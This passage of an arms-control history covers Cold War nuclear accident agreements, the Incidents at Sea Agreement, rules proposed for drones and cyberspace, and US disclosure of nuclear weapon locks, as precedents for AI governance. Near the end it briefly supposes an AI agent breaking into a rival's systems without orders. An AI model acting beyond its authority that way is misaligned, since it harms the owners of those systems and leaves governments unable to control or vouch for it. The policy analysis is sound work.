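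The Soviet side again asked about the alerts. Gromyko, still foreign minister, raised them with the American ambassador, and on 16 June Dobrynin raised them with Edmund Muskie, the new secretary of state. Muskie replied that human judgment stood between a false signal and a war. Reporters had asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American bombers preparing for take-off, raise their own alert and so set off a chain reaction. An American official would not rule this out and could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. Both governments had promised in Article 1 to maintain such safeguards, but the agreement gave neither a way to check that the other had done so.

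### Soviet silence in 1983 and 1986

The Soviet false alarm of September 1983, which Petrov judged correctly, fits the wording of Article 3 much better, because this time a warning system really had reported unidentified objects. The satellites had only just entered service, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Soviet False Alarm Incident and Able Archer 83* (2022) describes how they showed only one missile at first, and how some of the officers doubted that the United States would start a war that way. Relations were very bad because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

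Moscow kept the alarm secret, and the public learned of it only in the 1990s. No notice to Washington has come to light. A notice during the alarm would have been of little use, since Petrov had only minutes and the Americans already knew they had launched nothing. A notice afterwards might have led American officials to take Soviet nervousness more seriously that autumn, but it would also have told them that the new satellites could mistake sunlight for missiles, which would help an enemy plan an attack. Complying with the agreement would have meant revealing a weakness in Soviet defences when Moscow trusted Washington least, and the agreement left Moscow to decide whether it had to report the alarm.

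The 1971 agreement concerns weapons, so it did not cover the explosion at the Chernobyl power station on 26 April 1986. The Soviet response is still good evidence of how the government handled nuclear accidents 15 years after promising to report some of them. It told other countries nothing for more than two days. On 28 April, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant found radioactive particles that had blown in from the east, and Swedish diplomats started asking questions. That evening, Soviet television broadcast a statement a few sentences long.

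Governments responded quickly with a new treaty. By late September the International Atomic Energy Agency had a convention ready for signature. It requires a state to report a reactor accident if radioactive material may reach another country in significant amounts. As under the 1971 agreement, the state that has the accident is the first to judge whether it must be reported. But neighbouring countries have radiation detectors, so a large release is much harder to hide than a false alarm. The convention does not cover nuclear weapons accidents, although the nuclear powers said they would report those voluntarily.

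Soviet reporting improved almost at once. On 3 October 1986, an explosion and fire east of Bermuda crippled a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, informed President Reagan the next day and told him there was no danger of a nuclear explosion. It is unclear whether Gorbachev thought Article 2 required this. The submarine was burning near the American coast, where the US Navy would almost certainly notice it, and after Chernobyl he had a strong reason to avoid looking secretive again.

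### Risk Reduction Centers and launch notices

In the United States, worry about nuclear war by mistake had been growing since the invasion of Afghanistan. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, trace the American calls for new safeguards to the close calls of the early 1980s and to memories of the 1973 war, when the superpowers had nearly fought each other. Americans feared that one side might misread the other or that a third country might draw both into a war. One early idea was a single crisis centre with staff from both countries. The more modest agreement of 15 September 1987 provides for a centre in each capital, controlled by that country's own government (text in the United Nations digital library). Its preamble reaffirms the 1971 agreement.

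The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers opened in 1988, the American one in the State Department and the Soviet one in the defence ministry. They exchange written notices on standard forms over a dedicated link, with staff on duty around the clock. The 1971 agreement had not provided such a channel. The hotline connects leaders, so officials hesitate to use it for small matters, but a duty officer at a centre can send a notice without anyone taking it as a sign of a crisis.

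The two governments first made regular use of the 1971 agreement to give notice of missile launches, as Article 4 required. On 31 May 1988 they extended this duty in a new agreement (reprinted in Russian Life, 2009), which also reaffirms the 1971 obligations. It requires at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of a long-range ballistic missile from land or from a submarine, in any direction. This includes flights to Kamchatka, which the earlier duty did not cover. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will come down, and it stays valid for four days in case of a delay.

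Advance notice of missile tests has been the most dependable part of the reporting system because the tests are planned, announcing them does not embarrass the country conducting them, and its rival would see the launches anyway. The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 had none of these features.

A notice can still fail to reach the people who need it. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket, a Black Brant, from northern Norway to study the northern lights. *False alarms and incidents* (Podvig, 2025) ranks this event and the 1983 alarm as the two most prominent incidents in Soviet and Russian early warning. Norway had informed Russia and other countries weeks beforehand, but the message never reached the crew of the Russian warning radar. To them, the rocket could have been a missile from a submarine. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin,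 who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Russian officers soon worked out that the rocket would not land in Russia. How close the incident came to something worse is disputed.

Norway was not a party to the bilateral agreements, so they did not cover its notice. Article 3 may have obliged Russia to tell the United States about the unidentified object, but there is no public sign that it did. The failure was an ordinary administrative one inside the Russian government, and a treaty duty on the sender would not have prevented it. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would share early-warning data. They also agreed to notify each other of space rocket launches as well as missile launches. The centre never opened, partly because of disputes over taxes and legal liability.

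The older arrangements have lasted better. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* listed the hotline memorandum as still in force in January 2020. In February 2023, Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting U.S. and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and stopped sending the many notices the treaty required. A Russian deputy foreign minister at first suggested that launch notices would stop too, but Moscow then made clear that it would keep sending those due under the 1988 agreement.

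The centres were useful again on 21 November 2024, when Russia fired a new medium-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Russia's centre warned the American one about 30 minutes before the launch. The missile's range was too short for the 1988 agreement to cover it, and whether Article 4 of the 1971 agreement applied depends on whether a missile flying west into Ukraine counts as flying towards the United States. The warning gave American officers a reason not to interpret the launch as the start of a nuclear attack, at a time when the United States was arming Ukraine.

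New START expired in February 2026. The 1971 and 1988 agreements do not depend on it, and neither the United States nor Russia is known to have withdrawn from them. Missile launches are therefore one of the few things about their nuclear forces that the two countries must still tell each other about.

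## The Incidents at Sea Agreement and proposed versions for uncrewed vehicles

Governments can announce missile tests in advance, but warships often meet unexpectedly, so the Incidents at Sea Agreement sets rules for how American and Soviet crews behave during these encounters. It also provides for a yearly meeting where the two navies can raise complaints. People who want rules for military drones, cyber operations or AI often use the agreement as a model.

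### Collisions and mock attacks

In the first two decades after the Second World War, most dangerous encounters between the American and Soviet navies were near the Soviet coast. In the mid-1960s Soviet ships began to challenge American carrier groups on every ocean. They aimed weapons at the Americans, fired flares, dazzled crews with searchlights and manoeuvred dangerously close during flight operations. David Winkler's *Conflict and Cooperation* (Naval History and Heritage Command, 1996) quotes Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who headed the US Navy in the early 1970s, calling this "an extremely dangerous, but exhilarating, running game of chicken". Zumwalt had played it himself in the Baltic in 1962 and admitted that both sides took part. The head of the Soviet navy, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, complained that American warplanes shadowed Soviet cargo ships to intimidate them.

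On 10 May 1967, the American destroyer USS Walker was in the Sea of Japan with a group of ships hunting submarines. According to *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012), the Walker was trying to keep Soviet ships from disrupting flight operations on the carrier Hornet. A Soviet destroyer collided with it. The United States protested, but a second Soviet destroyer hit the Walker the next day. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, suggested that Washington consider letting the Navy open fire when Soviet ships did this. In the spring of 1968, President Johnson's administration proposed talks instead.

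Moscow had still not answered on 25 May 1968, when a Soviet Tu-16 bomber made several close passes by the carrier Essex in the Norwegian Sea. The bomber crashed while attempting another pass, killing everyone on board.

A mock attack may carry a greater danger of inadvertent war than a collision. It looks much like a real attack to the target's captain, who may have only moments to decide whether to shoot.

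The Soviet government finally accepted the American proposal on 10 November 1970. The evening before, a Soviet destroyer had collided with the British carrier Ark Royal in the Mediterranean, and Soviet sailors died. Winkler doubts that the collision prompted the acceptance, because no government bureaucracy reacts that quickly.

### The rules of 1972

Naval staffs negotiated the agreement in two nine-day sessions, in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington in May 1972. William D. Smith, in *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes the speed to practical talks between naval officers, held away from political attention.

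Article II of the agreement requires commanders to observe the international regulations for preventing collisions, which sailors already knew as the "rules of the road". These cover matters such as who gives way and what lights to show. Article III adds rules for situations that merchant captains seldom face. Ships must stay well clear of each other and must not hinder the movements of the other side's formation. They must also leave room for carriers launching or landing aircraft and for ships transferring fuel or stores under way, because these ships cannot turn suddenly.

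The agreement still allows ships to spy on each other, which was a large part of its appeal to two navies that both intended to keep doing so. A ship that shadows another must keep far enough away to avoid a collision and must not "embarrass" it, which in seamanship means forcing it into evasive action.

Article III also bans simulated attacks, such as aiming guns at a passing ship. Crews may not launch objects towards the other side's ships or shine searchlights on their bridges. Under Article IV, pilots must approach ships and aircraft with great caution and may not simulate attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them.

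The agreement requires ships in sight of each other to use the international code of signals or other signals that both sides have agreed. An episode from the Cuban missile crisis shows why agreed signals mattered. In his essay for Bahney, Reiber and colleagues' *The Pro and Contra of an Incidents at Sea Agreement for Cyberspace* (2021), the cyber policy researcher Alexander Klimburg describes how an American destroyer dropped practice depth charges on 27 October 1962 to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. The crew did not recognise them as a signal, and after the submarine surfaced, an American aircraft flew low over it and dropped flares. The submarine's officers argued over whether they were under attack and came close to firing a nuclear torpedo.

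The remaining duties are to share information. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, each side gives notice, normally three to five days ahead, of actions at sea that could endanger ships or aircraft. The two sides report incidents through naval attachés, the officers who represent each navy at the embassies, so a complaint does not have to start as a diplomatic protest. They also meet every year to review how the agreement is working.

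The first review led to a protocol, which the two governments signed in Washington on 22 May 1973. Each promised not to stage mock attacks on the other's non-military ships. This answered Gorshkov's complaint about cargo ships. The Soviet merchant fleet had more than tripled its capacity since 1958 and was exposed to Western navies worldwide.

The agreement sets no fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft, an omission as important as its rules. Soviet negotiators wanted such limits and kept raising the idea at later reviews. The American side refused, partly because limits would have hampered its intelligence gathering and partly because they might have set a precedent for the law of the sea negotiations then under way. Some American participants told Winkler years later that the proposal had probably been harmless. The Soviet navy had grown so fast that it had put young officers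 in command of its new missile ships, and a Soviet captain confided to an American delegate in 1971 that these officers' superiors did not fully trust their judgment. A nervous young commander can follow a fixed distance in metres more easily than an instruction to stay "well clear".

The agreement also has no rules for meetings between submarines, only for encounters that both navies could see. Its one provision on submarines requires surface ships to show a signal when they are exercising with submerged ones. Submarines survive by staying hidden, and a navy could hardly complain that a rival's submarine had come too close without revealing where its own had been.

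### How far incidents fell

The agreement is usually said to have reduced incidents from 100 a year to 40 within two years. Pedrozo takes this figure from an article by a retired American admiral, Eric McVadon, and doesn't define an incident. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Book Review* (2018) of Winkler's history mentions more than 300 reportable incidents since 1972 with the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies combined. At 40 a year, the total would have passed 300 in less than eight years, so either incidents became much rarer in later years or the two counts measure different things.

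Navies also fail to report some incidents. In a March 2022 order to the fleet, *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information*, the U.S. Navy warned that commands were underreporting encounters with Russian forces. It reminded them that they had 15 days to report a violation, and that an encounter officers had judged safe and professional might still break the agreement. Earlier counts probably have similar gaps. The bias could run in either direction, since crews may report more once their reports are used at a yearly meeting.

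The agreement also came at the height of détente, so some of the early fall in incidents might have happened without it. The 1980s are a better test, because relations were bad again and both fleets had grown. John Lehman, the US navy secretary, was building up the American fleet to confront the Soviet one and had no obvious reason to flatter the Soviets, but he said in 1985 that incidents were "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s".

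The Middle East war of October 1973, which brought an American nuclear alert, tested the rules within 17 months of their signing. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean. Pedrozo reports no serious incidents between them and gives the agreement part of the credit. But fear also gave admirals on both sides good reason to restrain their captains, so it is hard to tell how much the agreement contributed.

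### The yearly review

The yearly meeting gets much of the credit for the agreement's survival, and the best evidence comes from the years when it would have been easy to cancel. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the American landing ship Harlan County was watching Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. The United States counted six violations by Soviet ships and aircraft in eight days, and two more incidents followed. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes how the head of the US Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow on 12 May. A Pentagon legal adviser argued against it because the Soviets could treat a postponement as a breach and demand to renegotiate, and because the review was the place to complain about the Harlan County incidents.

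The Americans went to Moscow but declined the customary lavish outings. Their hosts were offended and kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan. Soviet delegates had previously toured New York and Newport, but the next year's delegation visited the Smithsonian museums and a home-improvement store in Virginia.

The meetings led to changes on both sides. Lehman said in 1983 that when the Americans brought up a pattern of harassment, "those practices stopped", and that the US Navy had changed how its fighters joined up with Soviet bombers after Soviet officers objected. The U.S. Naval Institute quotes an American diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s and heard a Soviet admiral admit that a Soviet pilot had broken the agreement and would be punished. The diplomat knew of no similar admission in the history of arms control talks. It was easier to make such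 an admission privately to other naval officers than in front of reporters.

The Soviet navy also had its own reasons to protect the arrangement. It had long ranked low among the Soviet armed services, and it was the only one with a direct relationship with its American counterpart. After a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner in 1983, Soviet ships interfered with the American search for the wreckage but stopped when the Americans warned them. According to an American admiral who took part in many of the reviews, Soviet officers made a special effort to restore confidence at the May 1984 review.

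Most of this testimony comes from Americans who attended the meetings and liked them. The Harlan County case does not depend on such favorable memories, because an American admiral wanted to stay away and a lawyer showed that going was in the Navy's interest.

The review was less useful when the two governments disagreed about the law. On 12 February 1988, two Soviet frigates deliberately bumped the American warships Yorktown and Caron in waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed as its territorial sea. The Americans had gone there to challenge a Soviet rule that foreign warships needed permission to pass. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) lists the Soviet action as an example of states breaking agreements that had become inconvenient. That is legally doubtful, because the 1972 agreement covers the high seas, and the Americans were relying on the right of innocent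 passage, which ships need only in a territorial sea.

The bumping was deliberate, so better signals would not have prevented it. The naval officers at the yearly review could not settle the dispute because they had no authority to change Soviet law. Diplomats took about a year and a half to resolve it. In a joint statement on 23 September 1989, the Soviet Union accepted that all warships may pass through territorial seas without notice or permission. Pedrozo attributes the change to a shared interest, since both countries had fleets that sailed the world and wanted other countries' coastal waters open to them.

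The meetings continued after the Soviet Union dissolved. By 1996 Russia had similar agreements with at least eleven other countries, including Britain and Japan. Some versions go further than the original. The European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016) quotes bans on hazardous lasers and on firing signal rockets towards ships. U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* reports that delegations met in Moscow in June 2016, and the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) records another meeting on 25 May 2021. The fleet order on underreporting went out less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and its stated purpose was to strengthen the American position at the next consultations.

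### Weaker arrangements with China

In January 1998 the United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which set up meetings like those under the 1972 agreement but left out its rules of conduct. After the mid-air collision near Hainan in April 2001, the two countries discussed the case under the 1998 agreement, in Guam that September and in Beijing in December. They had no shared list of forbidden acts to judge it by. The United States called the Chinese behaviour unsafe, and China answered that the American flights were themselves a threat.

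In April 2014, 21 Pacific navies, including the American and Chinese ones, met in Qingdao and adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which has no legal force. gCaptain's *Pacific Accord on Maritime Code Could Help Prevent Conflicts* describes a draft that told crews when to fire green, yellow or red flares and gave them a list of English phrases. Later that year the American and Chinese defence ministries signed a memorandum on encounters at sea, also without legal force, and in 2015 they added a supplement on encounters between aircraft. The supplement calls for a pilot who intercepts another aircraft to keep a safe separation but doesn't specify a distance. An article that the journalist Ellen Tordesillas quotes points out that this leaves split-second decisions to Chinese fighter pilots, who often lack experience.

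The 1972 agreement has no fixed distances either, so vagueness alone cannot explain why the Chinese arrangements have done less. A bigger difficulty is where the rules apply. In 2015 Marine Link reported that experts were unsure whether the rules cover all waters or only those that both countries regard as international. China claims a right to restrict foreign military activity within 200 nautical miles of its coast, where most of the encounters happen. In 2018 a Chinese warship nearly hit the American destroyer Decatur in the South China Sea. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* argued afterwards for a binding agreement that would make the two governments address their different interpretations of the law.

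Pedrozo, a retired navy lawyer who worked on the 1998 agreement, thinks a binding version would be a mistake. He argues that China would use the negotiations to demand the stand-off distances the Soviets failed to get, then use those distances to push American surveillance away from its coast. This objection fits what Chinese officers told Zhou's American counterparts about safety and staying away.

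Pedrozo also objects that a navy-to-navy agreement would not apply to harassment by civilian ships. On 8 March 2009 five Chinese vessels surrounded the American surveillance ship Impeccable. One belonged to the navy, two belonged to civilian agencies, and two were cargo ships. The cargo ships acted most dangerously, trying to snag the Impeccable's sonar cable and then stopping in its path.

Pedrozo also argued that the Chinese navy was too weak to deserve treatment as an equal. That argument is much weaker now. China had no aircraft carrier in service when Pedrozo wrote, and commissioned its third in November 2025. Pedrozo allows that a China with a global navy might come to value open seas, as the Soviet Union did in 1989. If so, the agreement's chances improve as the Chinese fleet grows.

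Publicity is a newer obstacle. The U.S. Naval Institute notes that commanders now often learn from social media that one of their own crews has been accused of a violation. Once a government has released a video of a rival's misconduct, it has less reason to wait for a private meeting, and the rival finds it harder to admit fault.

### Drones and the gap in the rules

On 14 March 2023, Russian fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper drone in international airspace over the Black Sea. They dumped fuel and flew in front of the drone, and one struck it. The drone was lost. Shugart (2024) writes in *Uncrewed but Confident* that this conduct would have violated the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the aircraft had carried a crew. The agreement dates from a time when military aircraft had pilots on board, and it does not protect uncrewed aircraft.

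The arrangements with China have the same gap. Shugart reads the definitions in the 2014 memorandum and the Pacific code as leaving out uncrewed warships. Under the memorandum, commanders are not to shine lights at a ship's bridge or lasers at people, but a drone boat has no bridge crew to dazzle. The equivalent acts would be blinding its sensors or jamming its control link, which the memorandum does not mention. The memorandum also relies on radio calls that an uncrewed vessel may be unable to answer.

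Like the American national commission on AI, Kahn (2023) wants to extend the 1972 model to uncrewed vehicles. *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* calls for an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement" that would give governments basic rules and a procedure to follow when an autonomous system is involved in an accident. The argument for agreeing on rules early is that military AI is still taking shape, so states have fewer habits to give up.

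Shugart, a former American submarine officer, proposes more specific rules, and the longer CNAS report makes largely the same proposals. Uncrewed craft would have agreed radio frequencies so that crewed ships could talk to them or their operators. They would carry standard markings and signals, and operators would fly uncrewed aircraft in ways that minimise the danger to other aircraft. Neither side would blind the other's navigation sensors or jam its control links. Each would have a way to announce that it had lost control of a vehicle. In a crisis, the two militaries could also name areas where they would send only unarmed drones.

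The United States and China could agree on rules for uncrewed vehicles in stages. The United States could first declare that it will apply the existing rules to its own uncrewed craft, preferably with allies. It could then ask China for small amendments to the 2014 and 2015 documents, and leave the more ambitious rules for later. Civilian regulations may help, since the 1972 agreement borrowed heavily from them. In early 2024 the International Maritime Organization, which maintains the collision regulations, planned voluntary guidance for autonomous ships in 2025 and binding rules in 2028.

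CNAS recommends concentrating on behaviour that a rival can check, because two governments that distrust each other will otherwise suspect cheating even where there is none. Its sorting of what is and isn't checkable includes the following:

| A rival can usually check | A rival cannot readily check |
|---|---|
| Position, speed and altitude | Whether software or a remote operator is in control |
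| Markings and lights | How the craft will respond to an attack or a close approach |
| On some craft, whether it carries weapons | Whether it carries a nuclear weapon |
| Radio warnings and identity broadcasts | Which state owns or controls it |

The right-hand column contains most of what is new about autonomous craft. A navy can see that a drone boat cut across its path but not whether a person chose the course. Anyone trying to check compliance with the 2026 US–China statement on human involvement in military decisions would face the same difficulty. CNAS does not quite follow its own advice, either. It recommends a ban on putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft and makes this the one rule that neither side could suspend, even though it lists the ban as hard to verify.

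CNAS thinks the rules probably would not have saved the Reaper, because the Russian pilots interfered with it on purpose. That seems right about the incident itself. But if the agreement had covered drones, the United States could have raised the loss as a violation at the yearly review, and Russian commanders would have had to defend or disown their pilots' actions. Lehman's account suggests that such complaints slowly changed Soviet habits in the 1980s, though the meetings then were better run than anyone could have expected in 2023.

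One argument for giving drones less protection is that losing a machine provokes less anger than losing a crew, so a government can shoot one down to show resolve and its rival can let the matter go. Shugart calls this a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation. CNAS's war game suggested that both sides might set the rules aside in a serious crisis for this reason, and CNAS's proposals would let either side suspend nearly all the rules at any time. A rule that treated a drone like a piloted aircraft could even make things worse by turning a minor loss into a treaty violation that requires a response.

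Autonomy also gives navies a new reason to harass each other. CNAS mentions that a rival may provoke an uncrewed craft to see how it reacts. Provoking a crewed ship reveals something about one captain and that captain's training, but provoking one drone may show how every drone running the same software will behave. The yearly review would have to adapt too. A Soviet admiral could promise to punish a pilot, but when autonomous software makes a mistake, the useful promise is to change the code, and proving the change would mean showing the code to a rival.

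### The dispute over a cyberspace version

In September 2020 President Putin offered Washington an agreement on cyber incidents modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. American commentators mostly dismissed the offer, partly because it would have given Russia equal standing with the United States. The Soviet navy had wanted the 1972 agreement largely because it offered similar standing.

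Bahney and two co-authors argue that the Incidents at Sea model does not suit cyberspace. Warships meet on the high seas, which belong to nobody, but hackers always work on equipment that has an owner and is located in some country. Two intruders do no damage by meeting on a network, so cyberspace has no equivalent of a collision. Hackers also do not display their weapons to frighten an opponent, as a bomber crew can by opening its bomb doors near a ship. They add that one of Washington's main complaints was that Russia let criminal gangs attack from its territory, and rules for military units would not apply to those gangs.

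Klimburg's essay, which appeared alongside theirs, tries to translate the agreement into cyber terms, article by article. Definitions would refer to effects, such as interfering with a service, because trying to define a cyber weapon is hopeless. The eleven norms of state behaviour that the UN General Assembly has endorsed would replace the rules of the road. The ban on simulated attacks could cover leaving large encrypted files in another country's power grid, where they have no use for spying and look like preparation for sabotage. One counterpart to "embarrassing" a ship is espionage so heavy that a foreign ministry has to disconnect from the internet. Klimburg also borrows from the 1989 Dangerous Military Activities Agreement, which lets the parties name areas for special caution, and suggests nuclear command networks as one such area.

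The translation is ingenious, and it shows that cyber operations can threaten or harm in ways that resemble the naval harassment of the 1960s. It is weaker on enforcement. Klimburg says the rules would not require clear attribution of attacks, but the naval review worked because both sides knew which ship had done what, and an officer could admit a fault without exposing a secret. A government that planted files in a foreign power grid will normally deny it, and admitting it would reveal how it got in. Most cyber operations are more like encounters between submarines, which the negotiators left out of the 1972 agreement, than like a destroyer sailing alongside a carrier.

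How strongly this objection applies to AI depends on where the system operates. It has little force against rules for autonomous ships and aircraft that move through international waters and airspace. Radar and cameras let the other side see what a craft did, even if it may not know why the software acted that way.

The objection applies almost fully to AI agents that act over computer networks, because they work on other people's machines and their owners may be hard to identify. One difference favours an agreement. A government hides a hacking operation that it ordered, but if an agent broke into a rival's systems without orders, its government would have good reason to say quickly that it had not meant to attack. However, a government that had ordered the attack could say the same. A navy that receives a loss-of-control signal can at least watch whether the vessel also ignores its owner's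 ships, while the victim of a network attack might have only the other government's word and whatever logs it chose to hand over.

Many failures of frontier AI would happen inside a company's own computers, during training or testing, where rules for encounters between rivals would not apply. The yearly meeting might still work for AI, with engineers instead of admirals reviewing the past year's incidents. But each side would have to volunteer failures that the other had never seen, unlike a collision at sea, which both crews witnessed and could photograph. Neither superpower was keen to volunteer its false missile alarms.

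## Sharing the locks on nuclear weapons

The American disclosure about permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on nuclear weapons, revealed more about a superpower's weapons than any of the agreements described so far. American officials told the Soviets that the locks existed and roughly what they did, but there is no sign that they handed over a lock or the drawings for one. People who cite the disclosure as a precedent for sharing AI safety techniques often overstate how much the Americans shared.

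### What the locks do

A PAL is a switch in the electrical path that arms a nuclear weapon. It stays open until someone enters the right code, which a distant commander keeps and sends only with an order to use the weapon. Thieves who took a locked bomb would still have its dangerous explosives and plutonium, but they could not cause a nuclear explosion through the normal firing procedure. The computer security researcher Steven Bellovin (2004) says a PAL guards against enemy countries, terrorists, American troops who have gone rogue or are under pressure, and America's allies.

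Interest in the locks began with worries about allies. In 1960 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked two physicists, Harold Agnew and John Foster, to study the idea. After its members toured NATO bases late that year, the committee recommended electronic locks to the president, according to a hearing transcript at the National Security Archive. President Kennedy ordered the locks on 6 June 1962. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) covers every weapon "now dispersed and to be dispersed" to NATO commands, whether for American or allied forces.

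The switches of 1962 were electromechanical. An operator connected a portable box to the weapon and entered a short number, and a mechanism inside turned until the circuit closed, much like the combination lock on a safe. Engineers could add such a switch to an existing weapon, but someone with tools, time and a good knowledge of the weapon might bypass it.

Later locks are electronic, use longer codes, and are part of the weapon's design from the start. They disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses. Some accept several codes, so a commander can unlock one group of weapons and leave the rest locked. Bellovin quotes a weapons designer who said that bypassing a lock should be like "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end". The lock sits so deep among the other parts that an intruder should ruin the weapon before reaching it.

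The difference matters for sharing because a country can describe a combination lock to a rival without revealing much about the bomb behind it, while explaining a lock built into the warhead soon means explaining the warhead. The codes are sensitive too. Bellovin mentions a claim that Kennedy's order led the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the American government, to invent public-key cryptography years before academics did, though the history is poorly documented.

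The United States was slow to lock all of its own weapons. In August 1963, after officials had promoted the idea to Moscow, the United States Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on locks for the main American land-based missile until a feasibility report was ready. The Navy did not put PALs on its submarine missiles during the Cold War, because a crew cut off from Washington might then have been unable to retaliate. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, later claimed that the Air Force had for years set those missiles' launch codes to all zeros so that nothing would delay a launch, but the Air Force has denied this.

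### How Moscow heard about them

The United States told the Soviet Union about the locks between 1961 and 1963, partly in public. The Saturday Evening Post, an American weekly that any Soviet diplomat could buy, ran an article about them. On 19 December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton of the Pentagon described the locks at an arms control symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan. He presented them as a form of restraint that the United States had adopted on its own, without waiting for a treaty.

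Soviet specialists also heard about the locks at a 1963 conference of Pugwash, an informal network of scientists from both sides of the Cold War, and at a meeting in Chicago. It is harder to establish what people said at those meetings than what McNaughton said publicly.

A speech had advantages over a secret offer. It needed no negotiation or Senate vote, and nobody could accuse the administration of passing secrets to the Soviets when American newspapers had the same information. The claim was also more believable than most official statements of good intentions, because Kennedy's order required extra money for the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the weapons.

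The Soviet government was deeply afraid of West Germany getting control of nuclear weapons, and West German pilots would have flown some of the American bombs in a war. A lock whose code the Americans kept gave the Soviets some reassurance, so the speech served American interests even if no Soviet engineer ever copied the device.

Podvig (2025) notes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that the Soviet Union never tried to explain its own command procedures to the United States. Those procedures were in some ways reassuring, since they allowed the Soviet Union to wait for nuclear explosions on its soil before retaliating. Podvig doubts that the United States would have believed such an explanation, given how sceptically it received the Soviet promise in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first.

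### What the Soviet Union did with the idea

According to some accounts, the Soviet Union had fitted similar locks by the end of the 1960s. This may be right, but people repeat it more confidently than the evidence justifies.

At first the Soviets needed locks less than the Americans did, because they kept their warheads apart from their missiles and aircraft. For the first decade the weapons industry stored and assembled the bombs. A special directorate of the defence ministry took over in 1958 and would have released them only on orders from the top. Soviet bombers apparently never flew patrols with nuclear weapons on board, and the early missiles stood on duty without warheads. Units checked orders against codes they had received in advance, but nothing in the weapon itself would have stopped an officer who ignored the procedure. Podvig says that blocking devices like PALs came "much later",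 but doesn't give a year.

Naval weapons were the exception, because crews took custody of them when they went to sea. One of these weapons was the nuclear torpedo on the submarine B-59, which its officers came close to firing during the Cuban missile crisis.

In the second half of the 1960s, the Soviet Union began putting missiles in silos with their warheads attached. Missile crews now had armed weapons in their charge, so a technical barrier became much more useful. Soviet designers were then working on a new command system. One of them told Podvig in 2002 that they had aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. In the system they built, the forces physically cannot carry out a launch order in peacetime. The leadership must first send a preliminary command that connects the links.

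*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, describes a further safeguard. The launch order carries release codes from the General Staff in Moscow, and the system would not normally transmit them unless the early-warning network had reported an attack. To strike first, the supreme commander and the defence minister would have had to order staff to create that report manually, so neither could easily act alone. This safeguard prevents some of the same things as a PAL, but because it locks the whole command system and not each weapon, it does little to stop thieves from using a stolen bomb. According to a note in the chapter, there is "almost no information" about the system, and the description rests on a few unclassified reports.

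The Soviet collapse provided better evidence. In 1991 Ukraine had well over a hundred long-range missiles on its territory, but it could not simply launch them because Moscow kept the codes. The Soviet Union clearly had working controls on its long-range missiles by then, but this evidence comes nearly thirty years after McNaughton's speech.

It is even harder to show that the speech had any influence. The Soviet leadership had its own reasons to tighten control after October 1962. Soviet officers in Cuba had shot down an American reconnaissance plane without Moscow's permission, and there were tactical nuclear weapons on the island. Kramer (1995), in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*, connects the crisis with Moscow's concern about who could use nuclear weapons in the field. The Soviets also disliked sharing such matters even with allies, and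 by Kramer's account they had not told the East Europeans that they were sending missiles to Cuba. The Soviet leadership would probably have wanted a way to restrain its officers whatever the Americans said. The American disclosure may have suggested a method or saved some time, but no known Soviet document credits it.

### Should a country make its rival safer?

The case for sharing locks rests on each superpower's stake in the other's safety. Agnew, who later directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, wanted to offer them to every nuclear state, including Iran if it got the bomb: "Anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this." John Morse, a former Pentagon official, wrote in 1971 that he found it hard to understand why the United States had not pressed earlier to help France make its weapons safer.

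Both remarks appear in *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding 2024), the most careful study of why governments have shared this kind of technology with some countries and kept it from others. Jeffrey Ding is a political scientist at George Washington University. His article covers both safety devices that guard against accidental use, such as sensors that distinguish a real flight from a fall off a loading truck, and security devices that guard against unauthorised use, such as PALs.

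One objection to sharing locks is that a government that trusts them will keep its weapons at higher readiness, as American officials feared Pakistan would. The American experience gives this fear some support. The United States could have removed its poorly guarded bombs from Europe, but Kennedy's order allowed them to stay and provided for more.

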